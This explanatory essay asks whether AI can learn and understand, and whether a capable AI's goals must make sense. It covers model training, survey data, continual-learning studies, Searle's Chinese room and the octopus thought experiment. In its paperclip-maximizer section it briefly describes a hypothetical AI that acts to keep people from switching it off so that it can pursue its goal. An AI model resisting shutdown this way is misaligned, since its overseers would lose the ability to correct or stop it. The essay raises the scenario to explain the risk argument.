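# Can AI really learn and understand, and must its goals make sense? Common objections and the answers to them

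## Two common objections and what the words in them mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do things people otherwise do by thinking, such as answering questions, writing programs and making plans. Some researchers argue that a system far more capable than people could do enormous harm if it pursued a goal that conflicted with human interests. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists more than thirty objections to this argument and sorts them into six groups. Many concern timing, regulation or the motives of the people who worry, but two that newcomers often raise concern the machine's mind.

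One objection is roughly that a computer does not learn or understand anything, but only shuffles symbols that mean something to us. Mind Matters' *Fearing the Terminator* (2025), a commentary on a book that warns of human extinction, offered this as reassurance, saying that people will worry less once they see why text-generating programs cannot think. The reasoning is that a machine would have to grasp what people want and predict what they will do in order to deceive them or plan around their attempts to stop it, so a machine that grasps nothing could not outwit anyone.

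The other objection is that a very intelligent machine would not have a silly goal. A standard cautionary tale about AI features a machine that turns everything within reach into paperclips. Many people find the tale absurd because they think a machine clever enough to do that would also be clever enough to see that paperclips are pointless. Yampolskiy's list includes the similar objections that a system as capable as people fear would not make dumb mistakes, and that superintelligence (intelligence far beyond the human level) brings benevolence with it.

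The two objections conflict, so a person can hold both only as alternatives. Either the machine understands nothing and is harmless, or it understands a great deal and has sensible goals. This is reassuring only if no system can understand enough to out-plan people and still keep a goal they would find pointless. Whether such a system is possible depends a good deal on what "understand" and "pointless" mean.

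Several explanations written for general readers answer these objections. George Dvorsky's *Everything You Know About Artificial Intelligence is Wrong*, published by Gizmodo in March 2016, sets "myth" against "reality" and quotes researchers who disagree with one another. *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* is undated but recommends talks from a 2017 conference. It comes from the Future of Life Institute, which works to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, took up the paperclip objection in *Intelligence and Stupidity* (2018). The newest answers are a large set of online replies to readers' questions that accompany *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares to which Mind Matters was replying. Staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the non-profit where both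 men work, assembled them. Miles, the two institutes, Yudkowsky and Soares all want more caution about AI, and their explanations argue for that side. Gizmodo's list is six years older than ChatGPT, and the Future of Life Institute's does not mention chatbots, so both treat understanding mainly as a question about consciousness.

### How a language model is made

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a language model, an AI system trained on text to predict the next piece of text. These pieces are called tokens, and each is a word or part of a word. Frequent words tend to need fewer tokens. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) gives the examples of "picture", which is one token, and "picnic", which is two, "pic" and "nic". Each model splits text in its own way. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one version of Meta's Llama model splits "Colosseum"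 into four tokens.

How the model processes those tokens depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The largest models have hundreds of billions of them. In the first stage, pre-training, a training program feeds the model passages from a huge collection of text. At each point, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program compares this forecast with the token that follows and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) describes the whole of pre-training as this one step, repeated over the collection. Nobody types in a rule of grammar or the capital of France. If the model comes to follow the rule or name the capital correctly, it is because the weights that make it do so also predict text better.

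The model uses the same forecast to write. It reads the text so far and computes the probabilities, then the software uses them to pick a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A reply of three hundred tokens takes three hundred runs. Lincroft and colleagues point out that on each run, the model can draw only on its weights and the text so far.

After pre-training, a model can continue text, but this is not the same as answering questions, so developers train it further. They usually start with example answers that people have written. They then use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model according to how well its attempts score. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI had people rank alternative answers and trained a second model to predict their rankings. It then adjusted the language model's weights toward answers that the second model scored highly. Türkoğlu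 reports that raters preferred a model with 1.3 billion weights trained in this way to GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights and no such training. For the largest InstructGPT models, the extra stages took less than 2% of the computation used to pre-train GPT-3, though that ratio dates from the early 2020s.

An AI can be trained on a score that doesn't depend on human taste. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero with a program that checked whether its final answers were correct and properly laid out. According to Türkoğlu, the model's accuracy on a set of American competition mathematics problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during that training. The program rewarded an attempt for reaching the right answer, whether or not it resembled anything a person had written. For this reason, Yudkowsky and Soares say in the online reply *Aren't AIs just predicting the next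 token?* that describing current models as pure predictors is out of date.

The weights normally don't change after training ends. A chatbot that seems to remember a name mentioned ten minutes ago is rereading it in the text of the conversation.

### What people think a chatbot does

Most of the public has a different picture. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the firm Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults, weighting the results to match the national population, with a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. One question was what an AI is doing when it responds to a prompt. In *How do people think AI works?*, Mishra (2026) analyzed the full dataset and found that 45% chose "looking up the exact answer in a database", while only 28% chose "guessing what words should come next based on patterns it learned". Another 21% thought it follows "a script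 of prewritten responses", and 6% believed that a human in the background writes each answer. Regular users did no better, with 27% choosing the prediction answer and 44% the database.

When the same poll asked how AI systems learn to write, 39% answered that the systems read huge amounts of text, 33% that programmers wrote down rules for writing, and 23% that people typed in answers to millions of questions.

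These figures probably overstate how firmly people hold these beliefs. The four shares on the first question add up to 100%, with no share for "don't know", yet 42% of the sample had never used a chatbot. The word "guessing" may also have put off people who had seen chatbots get things right. By 2025 popular chatbots could search the web, so some people who chose the database answer may have had that feature in mind.

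Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, a newer survey, used different questions and found a similar gap. It reports on 5,154 American adults who answered online between July 5 and August 1, 2026. The researchers drew them by quota from a commercial panel, not at random, and reweighted the results. Of these adults, 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works, up from 50% in late 2024. Asked to judge 12 statements about AI as accurate or inaccurate, they got 48% right on average, about what random guessing would score. Using a chatbot evidently teaches people little about how it works, since people who use AI every day averaged only 49%, though 82% of them claimed to understand the basics.

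The claims about a database and hand-written rules are factual errors that anyone who knows how developers build these systems can correct. Türkoğlu notes that GPT-3 answered 64.3% of the questions in a trivia test with no documents to consult and no worked examples in the prompt, so its knowledge had to be in its weights. *Puzzled By ChatGPT?* (2026) presents a jigsaw puzzle for teaching the public about AI, and one card explains that the model does not keep its training texts as such and cannot look anything up in them. Developers can attach an external search tool, but then the tool does the looking up, not the model. In one experiment that Türkoğlu describes, a model supplied with Wikipedia pages from 2016 correctly answered 70% of questions about the world leaders of 2016 and 4% of those about the leaders of 2018. When the researchers swapped the collection of pages, the answers changed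 without any retraining.

Both errors make the two objections seem stronger than they are. If a chatbot only fetched stored answers, it could produce nothing that people hadn't put in. If programmers wrote its rules line by line, it could have a senseless goal only if somebody wrote one, which is unlikely. But correcting these errors does not refute either objection. Someone who knows exactly how pre-training works can still maintain that a text predictor understands nothing, that a system which feels nothing cannot have goals of its own, or that real intelligence would reject a pointless aim. Informed people disagree about all three claims. The Future of Life Institute lists the idea that machines can't have goals among its myths, next to plain confusions about robots, but calling it a myth is premature because philosophers still disagree about it.

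### Three meanings of "understand"

Suppose a chatbot gives good advice on repairing a bicycle. Someone who asks whether it understands bicycles could be asking whether it can diagnose a fault that no manual describes, explain the repair, and adapt it when the right tool is missing. This is functional understanding, which is judged by what a system can do with an idea. Researchers can test for it by setting new problems, though they have to make sure the problems really are new.

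The question could also be about what happens inside the chatbot. A world model is an internal representation of how things are and how they change, which a system uses to predict or plan. The blog essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* explains the idea with a tiger. A brain can best predict what it will see, hear and feel when it meets a tiger if it is organized around facts about tigers, such as that they often pounce. For the bicycle, the question is whether the chatbot's weights encode something about how the pedals, chain and wheel drive one another, or only which phrases tend to follow which. Good answers are some evidence of a world model, but a chatbot could also answer familiar questions well using a large stock of memorized phrases, so researchers also try to examine its internal workings.

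The question could also be about experience, or whether it feels like anything to be the system. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of American adults and AI researchers, defined this as "the ability to experience the world from a single point of view", and included seeing, hearing, pleasure and pain. There is no agreed test for this.

The three occur together in people, so everyday speech uses one word for all of them. Murray Shanahan, a roboticist at Imperial College London, made a similar point to Gizmodo about "consciousness", saying that the word covers several attributes that occur together in humans and that a machine might have some without the rest. The objection that machines understand nothing is often persuasive because machines seem to lack experience, but its conclusion is about what they can do. Many people find it obvious that a chatbot feels nothing when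 it writes about grief. But outwitting someone requires functional understanding and probably some kind of world model, and it is far from clear that it requires feeling. The Future of Life Institute compares this to a driverless car, which does the same damage to the person it hits whether or not the car has subjective experience.

Many people go the other way and infer an inner life from fluent performance. According to the University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?*, two-thirds of the people its researchers surveyed thought that tools like ChatGPT have some degree of consciousness and can have experiences such as feelings and memories. "Some degree" is easy to agree to, and when a 2023 Sentience Institute survey asked a different question, only 10% of American adults said that ChatGPT is sentient. Nobody can show that the believers are wrong, but anyone who treats conversational skill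 as proof is mistaken, because a model trained on human writing would talk about feelings whether or not it had any.

### Three meanings of a "meaningful" goal

The paperclip objection is also ambiguous. A "meaningful" goal can be one that matters to whoever pursues it, one that human beings can see the point of, or one that is worth pursuing whatever anyone thinks. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a species of intelligent birds that evolved to feel deeply that a nest is correct only if it holds a prime number of stones. In *Orthogonality*, one of the book's online replies, two of the birds discuss why thirteen stones are right and nine are wrong. The number matters to the birds, but human readers can follow the rule and still see no point in it. Whether thirteen stones are in fact better than nine depends on whether anything is worthwhile independently of what some creature cares about, which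 moral philosophers have long disputed.

Goals can also be final or instrumental. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to achieve something else. *Orthogonality* gives the example of one person who learns carpentry because they need a table and a neighbor who learns it because they enjoy it. The two might take the same class and become equally good, but the first would have no more use for carpentry if somebody gave them a table, while the neighbor would still have a reason to continue.

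Nobody finds it strange when an intelligent person runs a paperclip factory for the money. For that person, making paperclips is an instrumental goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the thought experiment of the paperclip maximizer, a very capable AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. He chose a trivial product on purpose. The AI has no malice, but it is dangerous because its instrumental goals are not trivial. It needs metal, energy and money, and it needs people not to switch it off, because it can't make paperclips when it is off.

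In the story, paperclips matter to the machine, and everyone agrees that they make no sense to people as an ultimate aim. Calling the goal absurd therefore only repeats the premise. The objection also has to claim three things: that paperclips are not in fact worth pursuing, that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover this, and that the discovery would change what it does. At least one of these claims must be false if the orthogonality thesis is true. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 9*, Bostrom's thesis is that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is, with few exceptions.

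## Whether machines learn or only follow instructions

In the 1830s the English mathematician Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer controlled by punched cards, but he never finished building it. In 1843 Ada Lovelace, who wrote the most detailed early account of the design, warned readers not to exaggerate its powers. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. A person had to supply every step but didn't have to know the results in advance, and she thought the engine might reach answers that were too laborious for anyone to work out by hand.

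A century later, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) replied that Lovelace's remark was fair given the evidence she had, but didn't show that a learning machine was impossible. The Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any other digital machine, including one that learned. Turing also answered a variant of the objection, that a machine can never surprise us. He wrote that machines often surprised him, because people don't immediately see everything that follows from the facts they know. This is true, but it doesn't show that machines can learn, since a pocket calculator can surprise its owner without having learned anything.

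Turing's proposal for learning machines is a better answer. He suggested writing a program that imitates a child's mind, which would be simpler than one that imitates an adult's, and then educating it. One method was to use reward and punishment signals. Whatever the machine had just done would become more likely to be repeated after a reward and less likely after a punishment. Turing pointed out that these definitions don't assume the machine feels anything. He had taught a simple machine a few things this way, though he didn't consider the experiment a real success.

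He expected some readers to find the idea paradoxical, because if a machine's rules determine how it will react to everything that could happen to it, learning seems unable to change them. He answered that the basic rules stay fixed, while learning changes lesser rules that hold only for a time. He suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States, under which ordinary laws can change. As a result, the machine's teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

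Lovelace's remark survives as the saying that AIs "can only do what they are programmed to do". The researchers Gizmodo interviewed in 2016 disagreed about it. Richard Loosemore called it a fallacy left over from the early days of computing, while Peter McIntyre and Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford, held that AIs are largely bound by their programming. Much of this disagreement comes from the word "programmed", which can refer to a system's training procedure or to the behavior it produces. People write the training procedure, but they don't write most of a modern AI's behavior.

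### What the programmer writes and what the program finds

A small example shows the difference. Suppose a programmer wants a program to find the rule that connects two numbers, x and y. She chooses the form y = w·x, where w is a single weight, and starts w at 1. She has one data point, x = 2 and y = 6.

With w at 1, the program predicts 2 when the right answer is 6, so the error is 4. She tells the program to measure its failure by squaring the error, which gives (6 − 2w)². This measure is called the loss. The program then works out how steeply the loss changes as w changes. This slope is −4 times the error, or −16 at the start. The minus sign means the loss falls as w rises, so w should go up. To decide how far, the program multiplies the size of the slope by the learning rate, a small number the programmer chose in advance. Here it is 0.05, so w rises by 0.8. The program then repeats the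 calculation with the new w.

| Updates so far | w | Prediction when x = 2 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 2.28 | 4.56 | 1.44 |

Each update cuts the error to 60% of what it was, and after ten updates w is about 2.99. This method is called gradient descent. Nobody wrote the answer 3 into the program. If y had been 10 in the data point, the same program would have moved w toward 5.

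The programmer still chose the form of the rule, the measure of failure, the learning rate and the data. Anyone can see that 6 divided by 2 is 3, so a skeptic could fairly say that the program only did slowly what she could have done at once.

That reply fails when a model has billions of weights. The program still calculates a slope for every weight and moves each one a little, but no programmer could work out the resulting values in her head or recognize them as right if she saw them. Unlike the 3 here, a single weight in a large model usually has no readable meaning. Many different settings of the weights can also fit the training examples about equally well but give different results on new ones. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, stressed this point in Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 podcast interview *Richard Sutton*. He said that gradient descent finds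 a solution to the training problems, but nothing in it favors a solution that will carry over well to other problems. So the people who train a large model don't choose exactly what it picks up from the examples they give it.

### Programs that outplayed their makers

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a checkers program in the 1950s that improved by playing against a copy of itself. It scored a position by multiplying each of several features, such as how many pieces each side had, by a weight and adding the results. Samuel supplied the list of possible features, and the program adjusted the weights. In 1959 he reported that a program could learn to play better checkers than the person who wrote it after eight to ten hours of play.

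AlphaZero, which Google's AI company DeepMind announced in 2017, didn't need the list of features. DeepMind gave it the rules of chess, Go or the Japanese game shogi, and it learned by playing itself, with no human games to copy. It beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time, which could already beat any human player. Sutton, a chess player, told Patel he was impressed by how patiently AlphaZero gives up pieces for a better position.

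People still chose winning as AlphaZero's goal, and they had to train it separately for each kind of game. But its programmers did not know how to write instructions that would produce its moves. A program written from everything they knew about chess would have played worse.

### The complaint that learning stops

A more serious objection is that, even if all of this is true, the learning ends too soon, because a chatbot's weights normally stay frozen after training. Helping with a thousand tax returns doesn't change them, whereas a new accountant would get better with that much practice.

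Sutton argued to Patel that learning means doing something, seeing what happens and adjusting. A language model is trained on records of what people said. Once it is in use, nothing in its setup tells it whether it has just said the right thing, and it doesn't change when someone's reply differs from what it would have predicted. Sutton thinks this matters because the world is too big for anyone to teach a system everything in advance. A person becomes useful at a job by learning about particular clients and colleagues, and no training data could have included them all. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models eventually.

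Patel replied that a model working on a math problem sometimes abandons a failing approach and tries another, so it does respond to what happens. He also noted that language models given further reinforcement learning had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case, because a system can calculate the consequences of a step in a proof but has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world by trying them.

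Patel also asked why a language model couldn't be the starting point for a system that learns from experience. Sutton agreed that it could be in principle, but said that researchers who start from human knowledge have always become locked into it. His claim generalizes from the field's history, and he admitted that he was speculating about the reason. It gives some reason to doubt that language models will lead to continual learning, but it doesn't show that they can't.

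Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that keep learning, so both men now have a commercial interest in the argument. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton said of today's assistants that "their weights never change". When the interviewers raised the code-completion model of the programming tool Cursor as a counterexample, Javed agreed that its weights change in response to use. But as he understands it, Cursor gathers data from thousands or millions of users and makes one update for everybody, so no user can teach their own copy something specific. Sutton's "never" is therefore too strong, though weights are still usually frozen.

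### Learning from the text in front of it

A model with frozen weights can still use new information given in a conversation. This is called in-context learning. For example, if a user invents a word and explains what it means, the model can write a sentence that uses it.

*Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps, using made-up facts that no model could have met in training, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. The questions required some use of the fact, for instance whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. The model scored 4% without the fact and 91% with it in the prompt. The 91% is somewhat inflated, because the grading for both figures accepted answers that stated the fact correctly without properly answering the question.

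Whether this is really learning depends partly on how we define learning. The system can do something it couldn't do before because of something it has just read, but it loses that ability once the text is removed. *Cortex* (2026) calls this a memory failure.

People learn more than single facts from a job, and in-context learning is less impressive when a model has to work out for itself what is worth knowing. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested this in six fields, including software engineering and forecasting disease outbreaks. In one task, a system had to answer 40 questions about a database whose tables and columns had deliberately unhelpful names. It could make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scored higher for using fewer. A system that remembered what the names meant would need fewer queries as it went on. Halfway through, the researchers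 renamed the tables, so some of what the system had learned was now wrong.

Each system ran twice, once with its earlier experience available and once starting fresh on every question. The difference between the two scores measures how much the system gained from experience, so a model that was already good at databases doesn't get mistaken for a good learner. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, with its whole history left in the prompt, and achieved 25.4% of the possible improvement. So the systems did learn from experience, but they missed most of the available benefit. A common failure was to form a wrong belief early and keep it despite feedback that it was wrong.

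### Notes kept outside the model

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so a conversation can't grow forever. Developers therefore add outside memory, which is software that saves notes or past exchanges and puts the relevant ones into later prompts. This is usually how a chatbot remembers a job that a user mentioned last month.

An outside memory can last for years, but it helps only if the system saves the right things, finds them again and uses them well. In tests by Asawa and colleagues, a model that kept its own notepad achieved 18.2% of the possible improvement, less than the same model achieved by rereading everything. A more elaborate system that kept a "playbook" of lessons achieved 8.6% and cost more to run than any other. Newer systems may do better. Still, *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which tested eleven variants of leading models in 17 set-ups that October,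 also found that continual learning is a key challenge.

Finding the right note may not be enough either. *Learning on the Job* (2026) used a test in which an AI agent handles requests from simulated bank customers without being told the bank's policies. Leading models had completed about 25% of these tasks on a single attempt. When the testers put the documents each task required into the prompt, so the models had nothing to look up, the best models still completed only about 40%.

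### Changing the weights after training

The remaining option is to keep training the model while it is in use, as Sutton wants. The main difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages what the model learned before. The model uses the same weights for many abilities, so a change that improves one can harm another.

O'Neill and colleagues also trained twenty invented facts into the weights of Qwen3, a small open model, one after another, and then asked about the first nineteen without putting any of them in the prompt. The model answered 1% of the questions correctly when they had taught each fact by repeating the same statement, and 46% when they had used 24 varied examples per fact, including rewordings and questions with answers. The grading was strict, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the 91% for a fact in the prompt.

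In a further experiment, the researchers taught the model one fact and then ten more. How well it remembered the first fact depended mainly on how they taught the other ten. It later answered 8% or 9% of questions about the first fact correctly if they had taught the ten by repetition, and 44% to 48% if they had used varied examples. How they had taught the first fact made no clear difference. Even when the model failed every question about a fact, it usually still gave the sentence stating that fact a higher probability than it had before learning it. Some facts that seem erased may therefore still be stored but not retrieved, which leaves more hope of fixing the problem.

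Other attempts had similar problems. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes a method that lets each weight move only within narrow limits. After four updates, the model kept 31% of its recall of the first task. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) tested whether a model that could see only part of a long document at a time could compensate by storing the document in its weights as it read. On one retrieval test, the accuracy of a model with 27 billion weights fell by 47 percentage points when it could no longer see the full text, and updating the weights recovered essentially none of that loss.

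Sutton told Sequoia Capital that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable". He would give every weight its own learning rate, which the system would also learn, so that most weights barely change when a new example arrives. The system would also keep adding units with random weights, to replace the variety lost during long training. Javed said that developers couldn't simply apply this to an existing model and would have to train a new one from scratch, so it remains to be seen whether it works for a large language model.

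Continual learning already works in some narrower systems. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, used five years of data from the German engineering company Bosch to predict when machines would need maintenance. The factory introduced 25 new product configurations over time, and the model had to learn each one without getting worse at the others. Methods designed for continual learning cut cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives. Predicting maintenance is a much smaller problem than open-ended conversation, but machines can clearly keep learning at work.

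### How much a model has to read

Turing supposed, as a first approximation, that educating his child machine would take about as much work as educating a human child. For language models this was far too optimistic. A common rough estimate is that a child has heard about 100 million words by age thirteen. Meta said it trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens. A token is often shorter than a word, but that is still more than 100,000 times as much language.

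The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model, because a thirteen-year-old has also spent years seeing, touching and moving things, and started with a brain shaped by evolution, whereas a language model starts with random weights. The model also gains a working knowledge of law, medicine and dozens of languages, which no child has. But these differences probably don't explain the whole gap. An adult who hears once that Zorvathine melts in the cold can usually see why it would make a bad container for liquid nitrogen, and will probably remember something so odd the next day. Qwen3 could use the fact while it was in the prompt, but needed many examples to store it in its weights, and often could no longer use it after learning a few more facts.

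AI can learn in the sense that models know things no programmer wrote down, and a program can become better at a task than the people who made it. A deployed chatbot can also use new information that it reads. But most chatbots don't build up lasting skill from their own work, and the methods tried so far for giving them this ability lose much of what they add. Models also need far more text than a child does.

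These limits make current systems less useful as colleagues, and they may slow down a system that has to cope with unfamiliar circumstances for months. But they offer less reassurance about what a system can do with what it already knows. Frozen weights didn't make AlphaZero easier to beat. Sutton also pointed out to Patel that developers can copy an AI once it has learned something, whereas every child has to learn about the world from the beginning.

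## Arguments over whether predicting text can amount to understanding

People can accept that a language model learns things its makers never wrote down and still deny that it understands any of them, usually on the grounds that it only predicts text. Kelsey Piper's article for The Argument, *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, calls this "highbrow misinformation", meaning claims that are rarely false as worded but leave well-informed readers with a false picture. That label may be fair to people who repeat the phrase as a slogan, but some philosophers and linguists have worked-out reasons for thinking that handling symbols isn't understanding, and those reasons need their own answers. The skeptics also disagree about whether a machine without understanding would eventually fail in a way that revealed the lack, which matters for safety.

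### The Chinese room

In the 1970s Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but most people would answer that he didn't. Schank's programs could give such answers because they contained information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers concluded that a program like this literally understands the story.

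The philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, called this view "strong AI" and tried to refute it. He did not object to "weak AI", which uses computers as a tool for studying the mind. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to which others, and he identifies the symbols only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the people outside call one batch "a story", another "questions", and the symbols he hands out "answers". The rules are so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories equally well, but he understands those stories and not a word of the Chinese ones.

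The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A computer running a program does only what the man does with the Chinese, which is to handle symbols by their shapes according to rules.
2. The man can do this perfectly without understanding Chinese.
3. So running a program, however good its answers, is not enough for understanding.

Searle held that a program has only syntax, the arrangement of symbols, and no semantics, which is what the symbols mean. In his view, it lacks intentionality, the philosophers' word for the way a thought is about something. He accepted that understanding comes in degrees, and said that he understood French less well than English and German less well still. But he put the computer's understanding at zero, the same as that of a car or an adding machine.

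The best-known response, the systems reply, is that the whole system understands Chinese, and the man is only one part of it, along with the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Searle also thought the systems reply would attribute understanding to far too many things. A stomach can be described as processing information, so if suitable inputs, outputs and a program in between were enough for understanding, stomachs might understand too.

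Having the man memorize the rules doesn't settle whether the system understands Chinese. Searle reasoned that the system is then only a part of the man, so it cannot understand what he doesn't. But a part can have a property that the whole lacks. A person's liver weighs about a kilogram and a half, for example, and the person doesn't. Searle's comparison with a stomach is also weak, since it would be hard to interpret digestion as correctly answering new questions about restaurants. His better answer compares two parts of the man. The part that speaks English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the part that handles Chinese knows only which squiggle follows which. Defenders of the systems reply would say that this describes what the man is aware of, and that no single brain cell knows what a hamburger is either, but neither side has a test that the other accepts.

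In the robot reply, the computer gets a camera, arms and legs, which connect its symbols to things in the world. Searle noted that proposing this concedes that handling symbols isn't enough for understanding. He then imagined the man inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from the camera, and some of those the man hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before. Another proposal was to simulate the firing of every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replied by imagining the man opening and closing valves in a set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, and said that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese.

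Searle agreed that if a robot combined all these features and behaved just like a person, we would find it irresistible to credit it with a mind. But he said we would stop doing so once we learned that a program produced its behavior. Some critics objected that behavior is also our only evidence that other people understand. Searle answered that his question was what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do.

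Searle believed that machines can think, since he regarded the brain as a machine that does. He expected that an artificial machine with sufficiently similar nerve cells would think too, and that one with quite different chemistry might. He argued that the brain's physical powers produce understanding and that a program alone does not supply those powers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, his wider target was functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by its causal role and not by the material it occurs in. Functionalists remain unconvinced, because on their theory a system whose states played all the right roles would understand, whatever the man in the room felt.

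Searle wrote about programs with hand-written rules, but he said his argument didn't depend on those details, and a language model is also a program. The man in the room could run one by doing its arithmetic on paper. A model with 100 billion weights needs roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token, so at one operation per second he would need more than 6,000 years to produce a single token. This doesn't refute the argument, which has nothing to do with speed, but it is a reason to be wary of the feeling that the room obviously contains no understanding. That feeling comes from picturing a man with a rulebook, and nothing a man could do with a rulebook in an afternoon would produce good Chinese conversation.

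The Chinese room is no reason to dismiss AI risk, though people who find the risk far-fetched sometimes use it as reassurance. Searle assumed that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. If someone asked it in Chinese how to win a lawsuit or break into a computer network, the advice would be as useful as a fluent expert's, provided the rules covered those subjects. If Searle was right, a machine could outwit people without understanding anything, in his sense of the word.

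### The octopus and the coconut catapult

Another argument is that the machine will fail. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) wrote about models such as GPT-2, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They distinguished form, the observable part of language such as marks on a page or sounds, from meaning, a relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. They represented meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* an intent it can evoke, and defined understanding as working out *i* from *e*. For example, the intent behind "Open the window!" concerns an actual window.

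Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who message each other through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at detecting patterns and learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and replies in B's place. As long as A sends small talk, she may notice nothing. Then she invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks how B got on. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so it can only send something B used to say in similar exchanges, such as "Cool idea, great job!" Finally, an angry bear chases A, who has a couple of sticks and begs for help in making a weapon. Bender and Koller say the octopus would now fail to pass as B.

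Bender and Koller argue that meaning connects language to something outside language, and that nobody can reconstruct this connection from form alone. A system trained only to predict text has access only to form, so they conclude that it cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets. They reject the suggestion that enough text would solve the problem for the octopus in their thought experiment, which learns only from intercepted messages. People constantly have new things to say, they reply, so the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies.

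To support their argument, Bender and Koller asked GPT-2 for help with the bear. One suggestion was to punch the bear with a stick and then run to the store. They also had it complete the phrase "Three plus five equals". It gave seven, six, ten and five, and once began a story instead of giving a number. Bender and Koller argued that the sum was beyond any system trained purely on text prediction. This soon proved wrong, because GPT-3, at first trained only to predict text, could add small numbers. They could reply that sums involve only relations among symbols, so getting them right doesn't require a link to the world. But they would then have to accept that the octopus can do more without grasping meaning than they had supposed.

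Text may also contain more evidence about the world than the story suggests. In a related thought experiment, Bender and Koller imagined training a model on all the Java programs posted on the code-sharing site GitHub, with no examples of what the programs do when they run, and then asking it to run one. Colleagues pointed out that posted code includes unit tests, which state what output the code should give for a particular input. Bender and Koller accepted that a learner could get some of Java's meaning from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognize and interpret them.

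Ordinary writing contains many similar records, because people describe what they did and what happened, and they ask questions that others answer. An octopus that had read every engineering manual and shipwreck diary might give A useful advice on catapults but still be unable to pick out a coconut by sight. Whether it would know what "coconut" means depends on how much of meaning consists in recognizing the thing. The advice might matter more than recognition for helping or harming A.

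Bender and Koller also appealed to children, who learn language by interacting with people who are attending to the same things. In one experiment they describe, infants learning English picked up sound distinctions of Mandarin from a live speaker but not from television. This is good evidence about infants but weaker evidence about models, which are trained on far more language than a child hears and may learn in quite different ways.

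As Bender and Koller said, their octopus argument applies only to systems trained solely to predict text. They thought a model might learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, or from pairs of passages labeled with how they are related. Many current chatbots have trained on images as well as text, and some have trained on problems where a program checks the answers. So even if the argument is sound, it doesn't show that these systems can't learn meaning.

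### Parrots and meaningless tokens

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), which Bender wrote with several colleagues, gave skeptics the slogan "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means involving chance). The paper describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" that it has seen in training, "without any reference to meaning". The paper also argues that communication involves someone who means something, and that a language model has no such intention. When its text seems meaningful, the argument goes, readers have supplied the meaning, as people naturally do with any fluent text in a language they know.

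A historical researcher replied in Startwords' *Mapping Latent Spaces* that scholars routinely find meaning in nursery rhymes, folktale motifs and other patterns that never had a single author with a clear purpose. So text can be meaningful without anyone intending its meaning. This answers the objection that a model's text is meaningless, but not the objection that the model doesn't understand it, because something can be meaningful to people without understanding anything itself, as a ruined castle is to a historian.

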